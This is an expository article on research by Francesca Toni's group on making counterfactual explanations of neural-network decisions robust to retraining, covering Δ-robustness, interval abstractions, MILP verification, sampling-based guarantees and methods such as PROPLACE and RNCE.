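# Francesca Toni's research on the robustness of counterfactual explanations for neural networks

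## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why does it matter if the model changes?

A counterfactual explanation explains an automated decision by stating what would have changed it. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone with an income of £50,000 who applies for a £10,000 loan over 35 months and is rejected by the bank's machine learning model. The explanation is that the model would have accepted the application if their income had been £55,000. This gives the applicant a reason for the decision and advice, which the literature calls recourse. But if the applicant spends a year raising their income to £55,000 and applies again, the model could still reject them if the bank has since retrained it on newer data and the line between acceptance and rejection has moved.

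Francesca Toni, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has worked with Junqi Jiang, Francesco Leofante and Antonio Rago on how to tell in advance whether a counterfactual explanation will still be valid after the model changes, and how to find explanations that will.

The idea of explaining decisions this way goes back largely to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted an explanation that a company could give without disclosing how its model works. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured it. A person could use such a statement to understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change next time. They cautioned that advice on what to change suits models and settings that vary little over time, or models that the provider has "artificially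 frozen" for the individual.

### Why the closest counterfactual breaks first

Take a classifier M that assigns an input x (the applicant's data) to class 0, rejection, or class 1, acceptance, and a distance d between inputs. If M(x) = 0, the counterfactual is the input x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = 1

The constraint that the model gives the desired output for x′ is called validity. The objective is called proximity, and it stands in for the person's effort. Researchers mostly use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the rescaled features, which tends to confine the change to a few features. The formula omits a third property, plausibility, meaning that x′ should resemble real data. Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* that without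 plausibility, the answer is often a combination of features that hardly any real applicant has. Researchers usually check plausibility with the local outlier factor, which gives a score of +1 to a point that sits among the data and −1 to an outlier.

The fragility comes from the objective of minimising distance. With continuous features, the closest counterfactual x′ lies on the decision boundary or just beyond it. If x′ were further inside the acceptance region, moving it slightly towards x would shorten the distance and keep the acceptance, so x′ would not be the closest point.

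*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy model with two features that accepts whenever x₂ − x₁ is at least zero. If x₁ is debt and x₂ is income, both rescaled, an applicant with debt 0.7 and income 0.5 falls short by 0.2. The counterfactual is an income of 0.7, which is exactly on the threshold. If retraining then lowers the weight on income from 1 to 0.99, the score at that income becomes 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.007, and the model rejects the applicant. Advice to reach an income of 0.8 would have held until the weight fell below 0.875, but the applicant would have had to add 0.3 instead of 0.2.

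Retraining often does no harm, since the decision boundary can also move in the applicant's favour. How often the advice fails seems to depend heavily on the data. In *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022) computed exact closest counterfactuals and then retrained the networks with additional data. After retraining, 74% of the counterfactuals were still valid on a credit dataset, but none were on a diabetes dataset.

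Jiang, Leofante, Rago and Toni published that paper at the AAAI conference in 2023, and the group's later work on the problem builds on it. The main earlier method for neural networks was ROAR, a heuristic that Upadhyay and colleagues published in 2021 and tested on a small number of retrained models. Jiang and colleagues instead defined Δ-robustness, which makes it possible to prove that a counterfactual stays valid under every change to the network's parameters up to a chosen size.

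### Four kinds of robustness

"Robust" has several meanings in this literature, and the 2024 survey sorts them into four:

- Robustness to model changes: the bank retrains its model while the applicant is working towards £55,000, and £55,000 should still be enough.
- Robustness to model multiplicity: the bank has several models of similar accuracy that disagree about individual cases, and an income that satisfies one of them should satisfy the others.
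- Robustness to noisy execution: in an example from Leofante (2023), in *Robust Explainable AI*, a talk, the advice is to ask for £10,000 instead of £15,000, the applicant asks for £9,900, and the model should not reject them over the difference.
- Robustness to input changes: two applicants with nearly identical finances should get similar advice, so the bank should not tell one to earn £55,000 and the other £70,000.

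The last of these concerns consistency between people, while the others concern whether the advice works. One kind of robustness does not guarantee the others. The survey cites a result by Maragno and colleagues that, at least for linear models, robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are independent in general. Model changes have drawn the most attention. They are addressed by 18 of the 35 methods in the survey's table, and they are the subject of the AAAI paper and most of the group's work building on it.

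### From robustness to trust

Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why fragile counterfactuals undermine trust, and they are not equally good.

The most obvious harm is that an applicant can waste a year following advice that no longer works. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, had already described how this happens when a model is retrained between the time a person receives advice and the time they finish carrying it out. They argue that the explanation is an implicit promise, that breaking it makes the institution less trustworthy, and that people trust the institution less once they notice. This seems right, but applicants need more than advice that survives a model change. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers applicants who compete for a limited resource. If many of them follow their advice, the threshold for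 acceptance can rise, so the advice fails even though the scoring model hasn't changed.

The argument from liability is weaker. In 2023 Jiang and colleagues wrote that the bank "could potentially be legally liable". The claim is stronger in the 2024 article on interval abstractions, where the second rejection leaves a mortgage provider "liable due to their conflicting statements". Neither passage cites a law that would make the lender liable. Wachter and colleagues examined the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in detail and found that it does not directly address explanations as a guide to future behaviour. They suggested that a company could agree to a contract. If a contract is needed to bind the bank, an ordinary explanation probably does not bind it, at least under data protection law. Toni's group also mentions damage to the bank's reputation, which does not depend on legal liability.

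A fragile counterfactual also may not explain anything. Suppose the advised figure is £55,000, but the model rejects the applicant at £55,100. Jiang and colleagues note in the survey that the applicant may then wonder whether the counterfactual described the model's reasoning or was an artefact of the program that generated it. They cite a finding by Pawelczyk and colleagues that popular methods can return counterfactuals indistinguishable from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

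A valid counterfactual is a true statement about the model that made the decision, even if that model is odd. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the idea, noted that such statements describe what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality. So the old model would have accepted £55,000, and a later model's rejection doesn't make that false. But fragility does cast doubt on whether the £55,000 figure reflects creditworthiness or only one training run. That doubt hardly matters to somebody contesting last year's decision, but it matters a great deal to somebody using the figure to plan for next year.

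### Could the bank just keep its word?

A bank could deal with model changes without new mathematics by honouring the advice it gave, whatever the new model's output. Wachter and colleagues proposed roughly this, with an agreed outcome if the person meets the terms within a set period. Jiang and colleagues respond in one sentence of the AAAI paper that such a policy "may have unfavourable consequences for the bank". Leofante describes the provider's dilemma in his talk as a choice between standing by an old counterfactual that new data may contradict and dropping it, which would upset the person who relied on it.

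Ferrario and Loi point out that banks retrain models because circumstances change, and that in a sudden downturn the new model may correctly predict that many people who followed the old model's advice will default. A lender that honoured every old promise could then collapse, and if all lenders honoured theirs, nobody could get credit. This is a strong argument against unconditional promises but a much weaker one against limited promises, which Ferrario and Loi recommend. A bank could put an expiry date on its advice, or name a level of an economic index beyond which the advice lapses. It could also help applicants plan by stating the odds, for instance that it expects to honour 90% of its explanations in normal times and 70% under specified bad conditions.

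The group's answer also doesn't address who bears the burden of a model change if the bank does not. A counterfactual that survives retraining usually lies further from where the applicant started, so it takes the applicant more effort to reach. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) raise this objection in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they tested ROAR and two other robust methods, though none of the Imperial group's own. On most datasets, the settings that produced the most robust advice also tended to widen the gap in burden between demographic groups. They argue that this happens because robust advice steers people towards regions where favourable outcomes dominate the data, and those regions mostly reflect how the majority behaves.

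Their remedy is an easier way for the bank to keep its old advice valid. Developers tend to train several models before deploying one, so the bank can choose, among equally good candidates, one under which the old advice still works. If a given counterfactual stays valid under a randomly chosen new model with probability p, it will stay valid under at least one of k such models with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and five models, that is 0.83. However, the formula covers one applicant at a time, and the bank has to deploy the same model for everybody. In experiments with up to 100 candidates, even the best available model did not always preserve all of the old advice. The remedy also helps applicants only with the bank that adopts it, whereas a robust counterfactual has some chance of satisfying other lenders too.

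### What people make of it

All three arguments for trust rest on predictions about how people react, and the 2024 survey reports that none of the studies it covers had run a user experiment to check them. Researchers could test these predictions by giving people advice, letting them act on it, retraining the model, and measuring how their trust changes depending on whether the advice still works. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

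The closest study is *Improving understanding and trust in AI* by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026). They had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI system, then choose whether to leave the estimate to it. Participants who saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, did so significantly more often than those who saw no explanation. Ordinary single-point counterfactuals made no significant difference. Even the interval effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. No participant acted on advice or encountered a retrained model, so the study addresses whether counterfactuals create trust initially, but not what happens when they fail. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people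 rated counterfactuals on seven qualities, including trust but not robustness.

Other studies question proximity as a measure of effort, which matters because robust counterfactuals are generally farther from the original input. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that a distance weighted by how hard each person finds each change matched people's preferences 34% better than standard measures such as plain proximity. The exploratory survey in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) found that respondents preferred more distant counterfactuals, which they saw as a more detailed plan of action. If that holds up, robust advice may take less effort to follow than the L1 distance suggests, though people who choose a plan on a questionnaire may find it harder to carry out.

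It is also uncertain how much trust people lose when a model changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which users often kept trusting an AI system after an update had made it worse, and in which telling them about an update helped to repair trust after a failure. Those people were using the system themselves, and a borrower rejected by one may well be less forgiving. Still, telling borrowers that the model has changed costs the bank almost nothing, so researchers would need to show by experiment that robust counterfactuals do more for trust than such a notice.

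## What does it mean for an explanation to be provably robust, and how is it checked?

A bank doesn't know what its next model will be, so a proof that its advice will still hold under that model has to cover a set of possible models. Jiang and colleagues define this set by how much the network's parameters can change, then check the advice against every model in the set at once.

### Building the definition

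A neural network passes the applicant's data through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. In these papers the function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Retraining changes the weights and biases. As long as the architecture (the layers, neurons and connections) stays the same, each parameter θᵢ of the old network has a counterpart θ′ᵢ in the new one, and the p-distance between the two networks is:

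d_p(M, M′) = (Σᵢ |θᵢ − θ′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is straight-line distance. With p = ∞, which the group uses in its experiments, it is the largest change in any single parameter.

The set Δ contains every model shift with a distance of at most δ. There are infinitely many, so nobody could test them one by one. Jiang and colleagues instead build an interval abstraction, a copy of the network in which each parameter θᵢ becomes the range [θᵢ − δ, θᵢ + δ]. They adapted this from a technique that Prabhakar and Afzal had developed for verifying neural networks. The abstraction's output for a given input is also a range, [l, u]. If the bank accepts applicants who score 0.5 or more, the abstraction classifies an input as accepted when l ≥ 0.5 and as rejected when u < 0.5. Otherwise, the class is undefined.

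A counterfactual is Δ-robust if the interval abstraction classifies it as accepted. An undefined result counts as a failure, because some model in Δ may reject the applicant.

The toy credit model from the previous section accepts an applicant when income minus debt is at least zero, so its weights are 1 on income and −1 on debt. The applicant has a debt of 0.7. The counterfactual income of 0.8 remained valid after a moderate fall in the income weight, but with δ = 0.1 both weights can change by up to 0.1. In the worst case the score is 0.9 × 0.8 − 1.1 × 0.7 = −0.05, so 0.8 is not Δ-robust. In the 2024 journal article, Jiang and colleagues give 0.86 as a counterfactual that is Δ-robust. Its worst-case score is 0.004.

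### A network with two hidden neurons

The AAAI paper works through a small neural network with inputs x₀ and x₁, two hidden neurons and two outputs. All biases are zero and stay there. The outputs are:

y₀ = max(0, x₀ − x₁) and y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

The network predicts the class with the larger output. For the input [1, 2], the outputs are 0 and 1, so it predicts class 1. The desired class is 0. Raising x₀ to 2.1 gives outputs of 0.1 and 0, so [2.1, 2] is a valid counterfactual.

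If every weight can move by up to 0.1, the weights of 1 become [0.9, 1.1], the weights of −1 become [−1.1, −0.9], and the two zero weights, which link each hidden neuron to the opposite output, become [−0.1, 0.1]. At [2.1, 2], the input to the first hidden neuron ranges from 0.9 × 2.1 − 1.1 × 2 = −0.31 to 1.1 × 2.1 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.51. After the ReLU, that neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.51. By the same arithmetic, the second neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.31. The first output can therefore range from −0.1 × 0.31 = −0.031 to 1.1 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.592.

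With two outputs, the abstraction assigns a class only if the lowest value of that class's output is above the other output's highest value.

| Input | Range of y₀ | Range of y₁ | Class under the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | [−0.13, 0.13] | [0.63, 1.43] | 1 |
| [2.1, 2] | [−0.031, 0.592] | [−0.051, 0.392] | undefined |
| [2.6, 2] | [0.126, 1.166] | [−0.106, 0.106] | 0 |

The ranges for [2.1, 2] overlap, so it fails, and a small retraining change can indeed reverse its classification. Suppose retraining changes the weights entering the first neuron to 0.9 and −1.1, and those entering the second to −0.9 and 1.1, and leaves the outgoing weights unchanged. No weight has moved by more than 0.1, but the outputs at [2.1, 2] are now 0 and 0.31, so the network assigns it to class 1 again.

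The counterfactual [2.6, 2] passes because 0.126 is greater than 0.106, so no network in Δ can return it to class 1. However, the person has to raise the first feature by 1.6 instead of 1.1.

### Does the original decision have to hold as well?

The AAAI paper's definition also requires what Jiang and colleagues call soundness, which means that the abstraction must keep the original input in its original class. The example meets this condition because the second output at [1, 2] is always larger than the first. The condition is there because a counterfactual explains a rejection, and if some model in Δ would accept the applicant as they are, there is no rejection to explain under that model.

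In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues make the soundness condition optional. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if the abstraction accepts it, and strictly Δ-robust if Δ is also sound for the original input. They point out that many applications don't need soundness and that earlier work on robust recourse didn't require it.

The looser definition seems clearly better for someone who wants advice. Soundness depends on where the applicant starts, not on the quality of the advice, and it fails for the people who came closest to acceptance. For example, an applicant in the toy credit model might have a debt of 0.7 and an income of 0.65. With δ = 0.1, their score could rise to 1.1 × 0.65 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.085, so Δ isn't sound for them and no advice can be strictly Δ-robust. Yet every model in Δ would accept them at an income of 0.86, so at worst they would earn more than they needed to.

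### How a solver checks every model at once

Simple interval arithmetic can overestimate the output range of larger networks. It is exact for a network with one hidden layer and one output, because the hidden neurons share no weights and each can take its worst value independently. In a deeper network, the second-layer neurons all receive the same values from the first layer. Interval arithmetic does not account for this, so it may use a high value of a first-layer neuron when calculating one second-layer neuron and a low value of the same neuron when calculating another.

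Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which finds the exact minimum or maximum of a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. They fix the input at the counterfactual and give each hidden neuron j a variable vⱼ for its value and a binary variable ξⱼ for whether it is off. If the neuron receives values vₗ through weights Wⱼₗ and has bias Bⱼ, the constraints are:

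- vⱼ ≥ Σₗ (Wⱼₗ − δ)vₗ + (Bⱼ − δ)
- vⱼ ≤ Σₗ (Wⱼₗ + δ)vₗ + (Bⱼ + δ) + Kξⱼ
- 0 ≤ vⱼ ≤ K(1 − ξⱼ)

K is a very large constant. When ξⱼ is 0, the neuron is on, and its value lies between the lowest and highest totals that the parameter ranges allow. When ξⱼ is 1, the last constraint forces the value to zero. The lowest total can use W − δ and the highest W + δ because the incoming values are never negative. ReLU outputs are always zero or more, and the experiments rescale the applicant's data to between 0 and 1.

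The solver then minimises the network's final score over all the models in Δ. These classifiers usually convert the score to a probability with the sigmoid function, which maps zero to 0.5, so the counterfactual is Δ-robust if the minimum is at least zero. Solving this one optimisation problem is enough to check every model in Δ, even though there are infinitely many.

With p = ∞ and a single output, the check is exact. The abstraction contains only the models in Δ, so a counterfactual fails only if some model in Δ rejects it. With other distances, the check is conservative. If p = 2, for example, Δ is a ball of radius δ around the original parameters, and the abstraction is the box that encloses it. In a network with 81 parameters, the corners of that box are √81 δ = 9δ from the centre. Passing the check still proves that the counterfactual is robust, because the box contains the whole ball,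 but a failure may come from a model outside Δ.

The method also works for more than two classes, a case that earlier work on robust counterfactuals had mostly left out. The solver minimises the output for the desired class and maximises the output for each of the others, and the counterfactual passes if the minimum is at least as high as every maximum. In the journal article's three-class example with δ = 0.05, the desired class has a probability of at least 0.617, and the other two have probabilities of at most 0.345 and 0.038.

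Comparing separate ranges makes the check conservative again, even with p = ∞. In the two-neuron network, no shift in Δ returns [2.45, 2] to class 1: the second hidden neuron is always off, and the first always contributes more to y₀ than to y₁. But the lowest y₀ and the highest y₁ come from different networks, and the two ranges overlap, so the input fails the test. The test requires a first feature of about 2.57, although 2.45 is enough. Minimising the difference between the two outputs in a single optimisation problem would close this gap.

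### How large should δ be?

A proof of Δ-robustness is useful only if the bank has a sensible value for δ. Almost any valid counterfactual passes if δ is tiny, and perhaps none does if it is very large. In the AAAI paper, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers measure how far the parameters moved each time they retrained their model in the past. The journal article develops this into two procedures, for two ways of retraining.

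A bank that updates its model incrementally, by training it for a few more steps on new data, can measure δ directly. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on half of each dataset, updated them on growing portions of the other half, and recorded the largest parameter change, averaged over five updated models. δ ranged from 0 to about 0.3, depending on the dataset and the amount of new data. They used the value after training on 10% of the new data as their target. A bank that knows how quickly it collects data could convert such a figure into months and tell applicants roughly how long the advice should last. It would be better to use the maximum over the updated models, as in the AAAI paper, because some models will have changed more than the average.

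Other banks retrain from scratch, and then the parameters can end up arbitrarily far from where they were. For this case, Jiang and colleagues treat δ as a setting to tune:

1. Retrain several models from scratch and start with a very small δ.
2. Generate Δ-robust counterfactuals for a validation set, which is a group of applicants set aside for this purpose.
3. Count how many of the counterfactuals are valid under all the retrained models.
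4. If the figure is below 100%, raise δ and repeat.

Jiang and colleagues used ten retrained models, five trained on all the data and five on the original data with 1% removed. The resulting δ was much smaller than the one from incremental retraining, about the size of the parameter change after training on 2% of the new data. They take this as confirming that Δ-robustness is conservative, since protecting explanations against every small shift was enough for them to hold up under these retrained models.

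That seems fair, but it changes what δ means. In the incremental case, δ estimates how far the next model will move, and the proof covers that model if the estimate holds. In the tuned case, the retrained models may well lie outside Δ, so δ is a safety margin that worked on a sample. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) makes the same distinction between what such a certificate covers and how counterfactuals fare after retraining.

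### Why the exact check is hard

Leofante and three researchers at the University of Verona then proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether Δ contains a model that breaks a given counterfactual (Marzari et al., 2024, *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*). Anyone who has such a model can confirm that it breaks the counterfactual by running the counterfactual through it once. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently determine in every case whether such a model exists.

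The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about robustness. The puzzle is to find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and it is a standard example of an NP-complete problem. Given any such puzzle, Marzari and colleagues construct a network, a counterfactual and a δ as follows:

1. For each variable, a constant passes through two weights. Depending on where the weights fall within their ranges, the result can be anything from 0, for false, to 1, for true.
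2. Further neurons check that each of these values is close to 0 or 1, and others compute "not" and "or" to determine which clauses hold.
3. The last neuron's output can fall below 0.5 only if every value is close to 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

A shift that makes the network reject the counterfactual therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An earlier proof for neural networks encoded the solution in the input. Here the input is fixed, so the solution has to be encoded in the choice of weights, which makes the construction considerably harder.

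This result concerns the worst case, and the MILP check can still be useful. The journal article's networks have two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons, so the solver handles at most 40 binary variables. But each extra neuron can double the number of on-off combinations, and the method only works for networks that can be encoded as linear constraints.

### Sampling models instead

Marzari and colleagues respond with AP∆S, a method that provides high confidence about nearly all models in Δ instead of certainty about every one. Hamman and colleagues had already published a probabilistic guarantee for a different set of changes, in which the parameters can move any distance provided that the model's output at each point stays the same on average and doesn't vary much. Marzari and colleagues proved that a guarantee for one set doesn't imply a guarantee for the other. When they shifted parameters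 at random within Δ on three datasets, the average output differed significantly from the original for at least half of the counterfactuals in every setting.

*Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) presents the current form of AP∆S. Its basic test draws n random networks from Δ by changing each parameter by a random amount of up to δ, then runs the counterfactual through all of them. The counterfactual fails if any network does not assign it the desired class.

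Suppose that less than a fraction R of the networks in Δ accept the counterfactual. The chance that n random networks all accept it is then below Rⁿ. If they all do accept it, the user can conclude with confidence α = 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of Δ does. Solving for n gives:

n = log(1 − α) / log R

For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the networks accept, n is 1,378. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network.

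AP∆S uses this test to find the largest δ that a counterfactual can tolerate:

1. Test a very small δ. If the counterfactual fails, return zero.
2. Keep doubling δ until the counterfactual fails.
3. Search between the last success and the first failure, halving the gap each time, until the gap is no larger than the initial δ.

The result can be at most the initial δ below the true worst-case limit, because below that limit every network accepts and no sample can fail. It can be well above the limit, because sampling may miss rare networks that reject. In the toy credit model with δ = 0.1, an income of 0.85 is not quite Δ-robust, because about 1 in 1,900 of the models in Δ reject it. A round of 1,378 samples would miss all of those models nearly half the time.

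The difference is larger in a real network, because the worst case requires many parameters to move in unhelpful directions together, which rarely happens in random draws. For counterfactuals on the diabetes data, the exact check certified an average δ of 0.11 and AP∆S certified 0.17. On a credit dataset, the figures were 0.05 and 0.15. To test the weaker guarantee, Marzari and colleagues used AP∆S on a tiny network to find a δ at which at least 90% of shifts should be safe, then split the parameter ranges into pieces to verify exactly. They proved about 92% of the pieces safe and left the rest undecided.

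The confidence figure is slightly too high for the whole search because it applies to a single round of sampling, and the search runs many rounds, any of which could be passed by chance. A search from δ = 0.0001 to about 0.17 takes about 20 rounds, which could raise the risk of a wrong certificate from 0.1% to around 2%. Testing a fresh sample at the final δ would fix this, and Kostrzewa and Zięba report an independent check of this kind in their comparison.

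AP∆S only has to run the network, so it also works on architectures that are impractical for the MILP check. Marzari and colleagues applied it to TabNet, a network for tabular data that uses an attention mechanism to select features. On the diabetes data, computing a certificate for a TabNet with about 31,000 parameters took around 5 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary network with 81 parameters. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, up to 126,000.

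A bigger limitation is that the 99.5% refers to networks drawn uniformly at random from Δ, whereas training moves the parameters together in whatever direction fits the new data, and that direction could hurt a particular applicant. The exact check covers that case whenever the new model is in Δ, but with AP∆S the bank's next model could be among the other 0.5%.

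## How are robust explanations produced, and what do they cost?

The check for Δ-robustness works on counterfactuals from any method, so Jiang and colleagues first used it to evaluate existing methods. For the AAAI paper, they trained a small network on each of four datasets, covering diabetes, air pollution, small business loans and consumer credit. They generated 50 counterfactuals per dataset with each method. They then measured Δ-validity, the percentage of inputs whose counterfactuals are Δ-robust, while raising δ from zero to the largest value that still left at least 50 original decisions unchanged.

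Three standard methods did badly. Two use gradient descent, which adjusts the input in small steps. One of these follows Wachter and colleagues, and the other, Proto, also moves the input towards typical members of the desired class. The third method uses MILP to find the exact closest counterfactual. For all three, Δ-validity fell quickly to zero, even when δ was a tenth of the largest value tested, which on the diabetes data is a change of about 0.01 in each parameter. A Δ-validity of zero means that for each counterfactual, some shift within δ would make it fail, but they won't necessarily all fail.

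ROAR held up better, though its Δ-validity also declined as δ grew. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, designed it to find the x′ that minimises

max over shifts in Δ of loss(x′) + λ d(x, x′)

The loss measures how far the shifted model is from accepting x′, and λ sets the weight given to distance. ROAR alternates between finding the shift that raises the loss most for the current x′ and moving x′ slightly to reduce the sum of the loss and the weighted distance under that shift.

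ROAR doesn't prove anything about a neural network, because it replaces the network with a linear model fitted around the applicant's original data and then shifts that model's weights. The network may behave quite differently from the linear model where the counterfactual ends up. ROAR also weighs acceptance against distance instead of requiring it, so the search can settle on a point that some shifted model rejects. In the AAAI experiments, 18% of ROAR's counterfactuals on the diabetes data weren't valid even for the original network.

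### Test, move further away, repeat

The AAAI paper's own algorithm adds the robustness check to an existing method:

1. Generate a counterfactual with the existing method.
2. Check whether it is Δ-robust, and return it if so.
3. Otherwise, change a setting so that the next counterfactual lies further inside the desired class, and go back to step 1.
4. Give up after a fixed number of attempts.

With the exact solver, the setting is the minimum score that the network must give the counterfactual, which starts at zero and rises by 0.2 with each attempt. The group's papers call this version MILP-R, MCE-R or MCER, but "iterative MILP" describes it better. It took 35 attempts on average in the AAAI experiments.

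The toy credit model shows how this method can require a larger change than necessary. The applicant has a debt of 0.7 and an income of 0.5 and can change only their income, and δ is 0.1. The first attempt gives an income of 0.7, which fails the check. The second requires a score of 0.2, which raises the income to 0.9, and this passes. An income of 0.86 would have been enough, so smaller steps would save the applicant some effort.

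Even with smaller steps, the iterative algorithm can return a larger change than necessary because it uses the original model's score to guide its search. If the applicant can also pay off debt, the solver may return either change, since the original model treats a cut in debt as equivalent to an equal rise in income. But the worst model in Δ has a weight of 0.9 on income and −1.1 on debt, which makes paying off debt more effective. Cutting debt by 0.29 is enough for Δ-robustness, whereas raising income takes 0.36.

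The iterative procedure can also fail to find a robust counterfactual when one exists. This happened mostly with the gradient methods, probably because they get stuck at locally good solutions. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues set δ to 0.061 on the Adult income dataset. None of the counterfactuals from the iterative version of the Wachter method were Δ-robust, compared with 9% from iterative Proto and 100% from iterative MILP.

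### Searching for the model that breaks the advice

PROPLACE, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the ACML conference in 2023, looks for the closest robust counterfactual directly:

1. Find the k training points nearest to the applicant that are Δ-robust. Restrict the search to the region spanned by these points and the applicant's own data, meaning all of their weighted averages.
2. Start a list of models that contains only the current one.
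3. Find the closest counterfactual in the region that is valid for every model on the list.
4. Find the model in Δ that gives this counterfactual the lowest score. If even that model accepts it, return it. Otherwise, add the model to the list and go back to step 3.

In the toy example, ignoring the restriction to a region, step 3 might first give an income of 0.7. The worst model for that point, with weights of 0.9 and −1.1, scores it −0.14, so the search adds that model to the list. The closest counterfactual that satisfies both models keeps income at 0.5 and cuts debt to 0.409. No model in Δ scores this point below zero, so the search ends after two rounds with the closest robust counterfactual.

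PROPLACE always finds an answer if at least one training point is Δ-robust, because robust training points are themselves acceptable answers. The answer is the closest Δ-robust counterfactual in the region, up to a small numerical tolerance, but a closer one may exist outside the region.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the search ends. Each new counterfactual has to repair the failures of all the earlier ones, so it must lie at least a certain distance from each of them, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit in the region. The number of rounds is below

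(2RL/t + 1)ᵈ

where R is the radius of a ball containing the possible answers, L limits how steeply the network's output can change, t is the tolerance and d is the number of features. This grows exponentially with d, so it is no use for predicting the running time. Each round also adds another copy of the network to the optimisation problem in step 3.

### Starting from a real case

The journal article's method, Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations (RNCE), is simpler. It checks the training points that the model places in the desired class, nearest first, and returns the first one that is Δ-robust. An optional line search then moves from that point towards the applicant in steps of 5% and keeps the closest position that is still Δ-robust.

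Like PROPLACE, RNCE succeeds when some training point is Δ-robust, but it doesn't guarantee the closest robust counterfactual in a wider region. Without the line search, it returns an actual record from the training data. This helps plausibility, though a bank might have privacy concerns about showing one customer's details to another.

### How much further people have to go

The AAAI paper tested the iterative algorithm by generating counterfactuals for a network trained on half of each dataset, then retraining the network on both halves. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals valid after retraining, first for the ordinary method and then for its iterative version. The Wachter method was not run on the credit data because it handles only continuous features.

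| Method | Diabetes | Air pollution | Business loans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0% → 100% | 32% → 100% | 92% → 92% | – |
| Proto | 18% → 96% | 32% → 100% | 6% → 88% | 22% → 30% |
| MILP | 0% → 100% | 32% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 74% → 100% |

Jiang and colleagues write that the algorithm raised validity by 68–100%, but three of the eleven gains in their table are only 0, 8 and 26 percentage points. The obvious explanation for two of these is that the ordinary counterfactuals were already fairly reliable. The third, Proto on the credit data, is a failure, since its iterative version produced valid counterfactuals for only 32% of inputs even before retraining.

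The extra distance varied a lot. For MILP, the average distance more than quadrupled on the diabetes data, from 0.049 to 0.212, but rose only from 0.024 to 0.031 on the credit data. The robust counterfactuals were also less plausible. On the diabetes data, the local outlier factor classed 37 of the 50 robust MILP counterfactuals as outliers, compared with one of the 50 ordinary ones. A person acting on one of these outliers would need an unusual combination of features, which may be much harder to achieve than the distance suggests.

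The journal article has a more thorough comparison, with 100 test inputs per dataset (20 for each of five random seeds) and 15 retrained models. These are some of its results for HELOC, a home equity credit dataset. Here the outlier score is the raw local outlier factor, which is close to 1 for typical points and higher for outliers.

| Method | Valid after retraining | Distance | Outlier score |
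|---|---|---|---|
| Exact closest counterfactual | 22% | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| Iterative MILP, δ = 0.02 | 100% | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| Iterative MILP, δ = 0.04 | 100% | 0.049 | 3.04 |
| RNCE with line search, δ = 0.02 | 100% | 0.080 | 1.04 |
| RNCE with line search, δ = 0.04 | 100% | 0.150 | 1.13 |
| ST-CE | 100% | 0.078 | 1.04 |
| ROAR | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 |

The 100% figures at δ = 0.02 are partly due to how Jiang and colleagues chose δ. They had tuned it until RNCE's advice remained valid after similar retraining on a separate set of applicants.

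The most informative comparison is with ST-CE, a heuristic from Hamman and colleagues that also picks training points, using a test based on how confident the network is around each point. All of its counterfactuals survived retraining, though only 40% were Δ-robust at δ = 0.02. On all four of the article's datasets, RNCE's distances at the tuned δ were within about 15% of ST-CE's. Since ST-CE works about as well in practice, requiring a proof adds very little distance for the applicant. Most of RNCE's extra distance comes from requiring advice that is both reliable and plausible.

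Iterative MILP's counterfactuals require smaller changes from applicants but are less plausible. The group designed PROPLACE to produce counterfactuals that are both close to the original input and plausible. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 inputs from each of four datasets, with 20 retrained models per dataset. Every counterfactual from both methods was Δ-robust and remained valid after retraining.

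| Dataset | PROPLACE: distance | PROPLACE: outlier score | Iterative MILP: distance | Iterative MILP: outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.046 | 1.22 | 0.024 | 1.69 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.039 | 1.24 | 0.040 | 1.71 |
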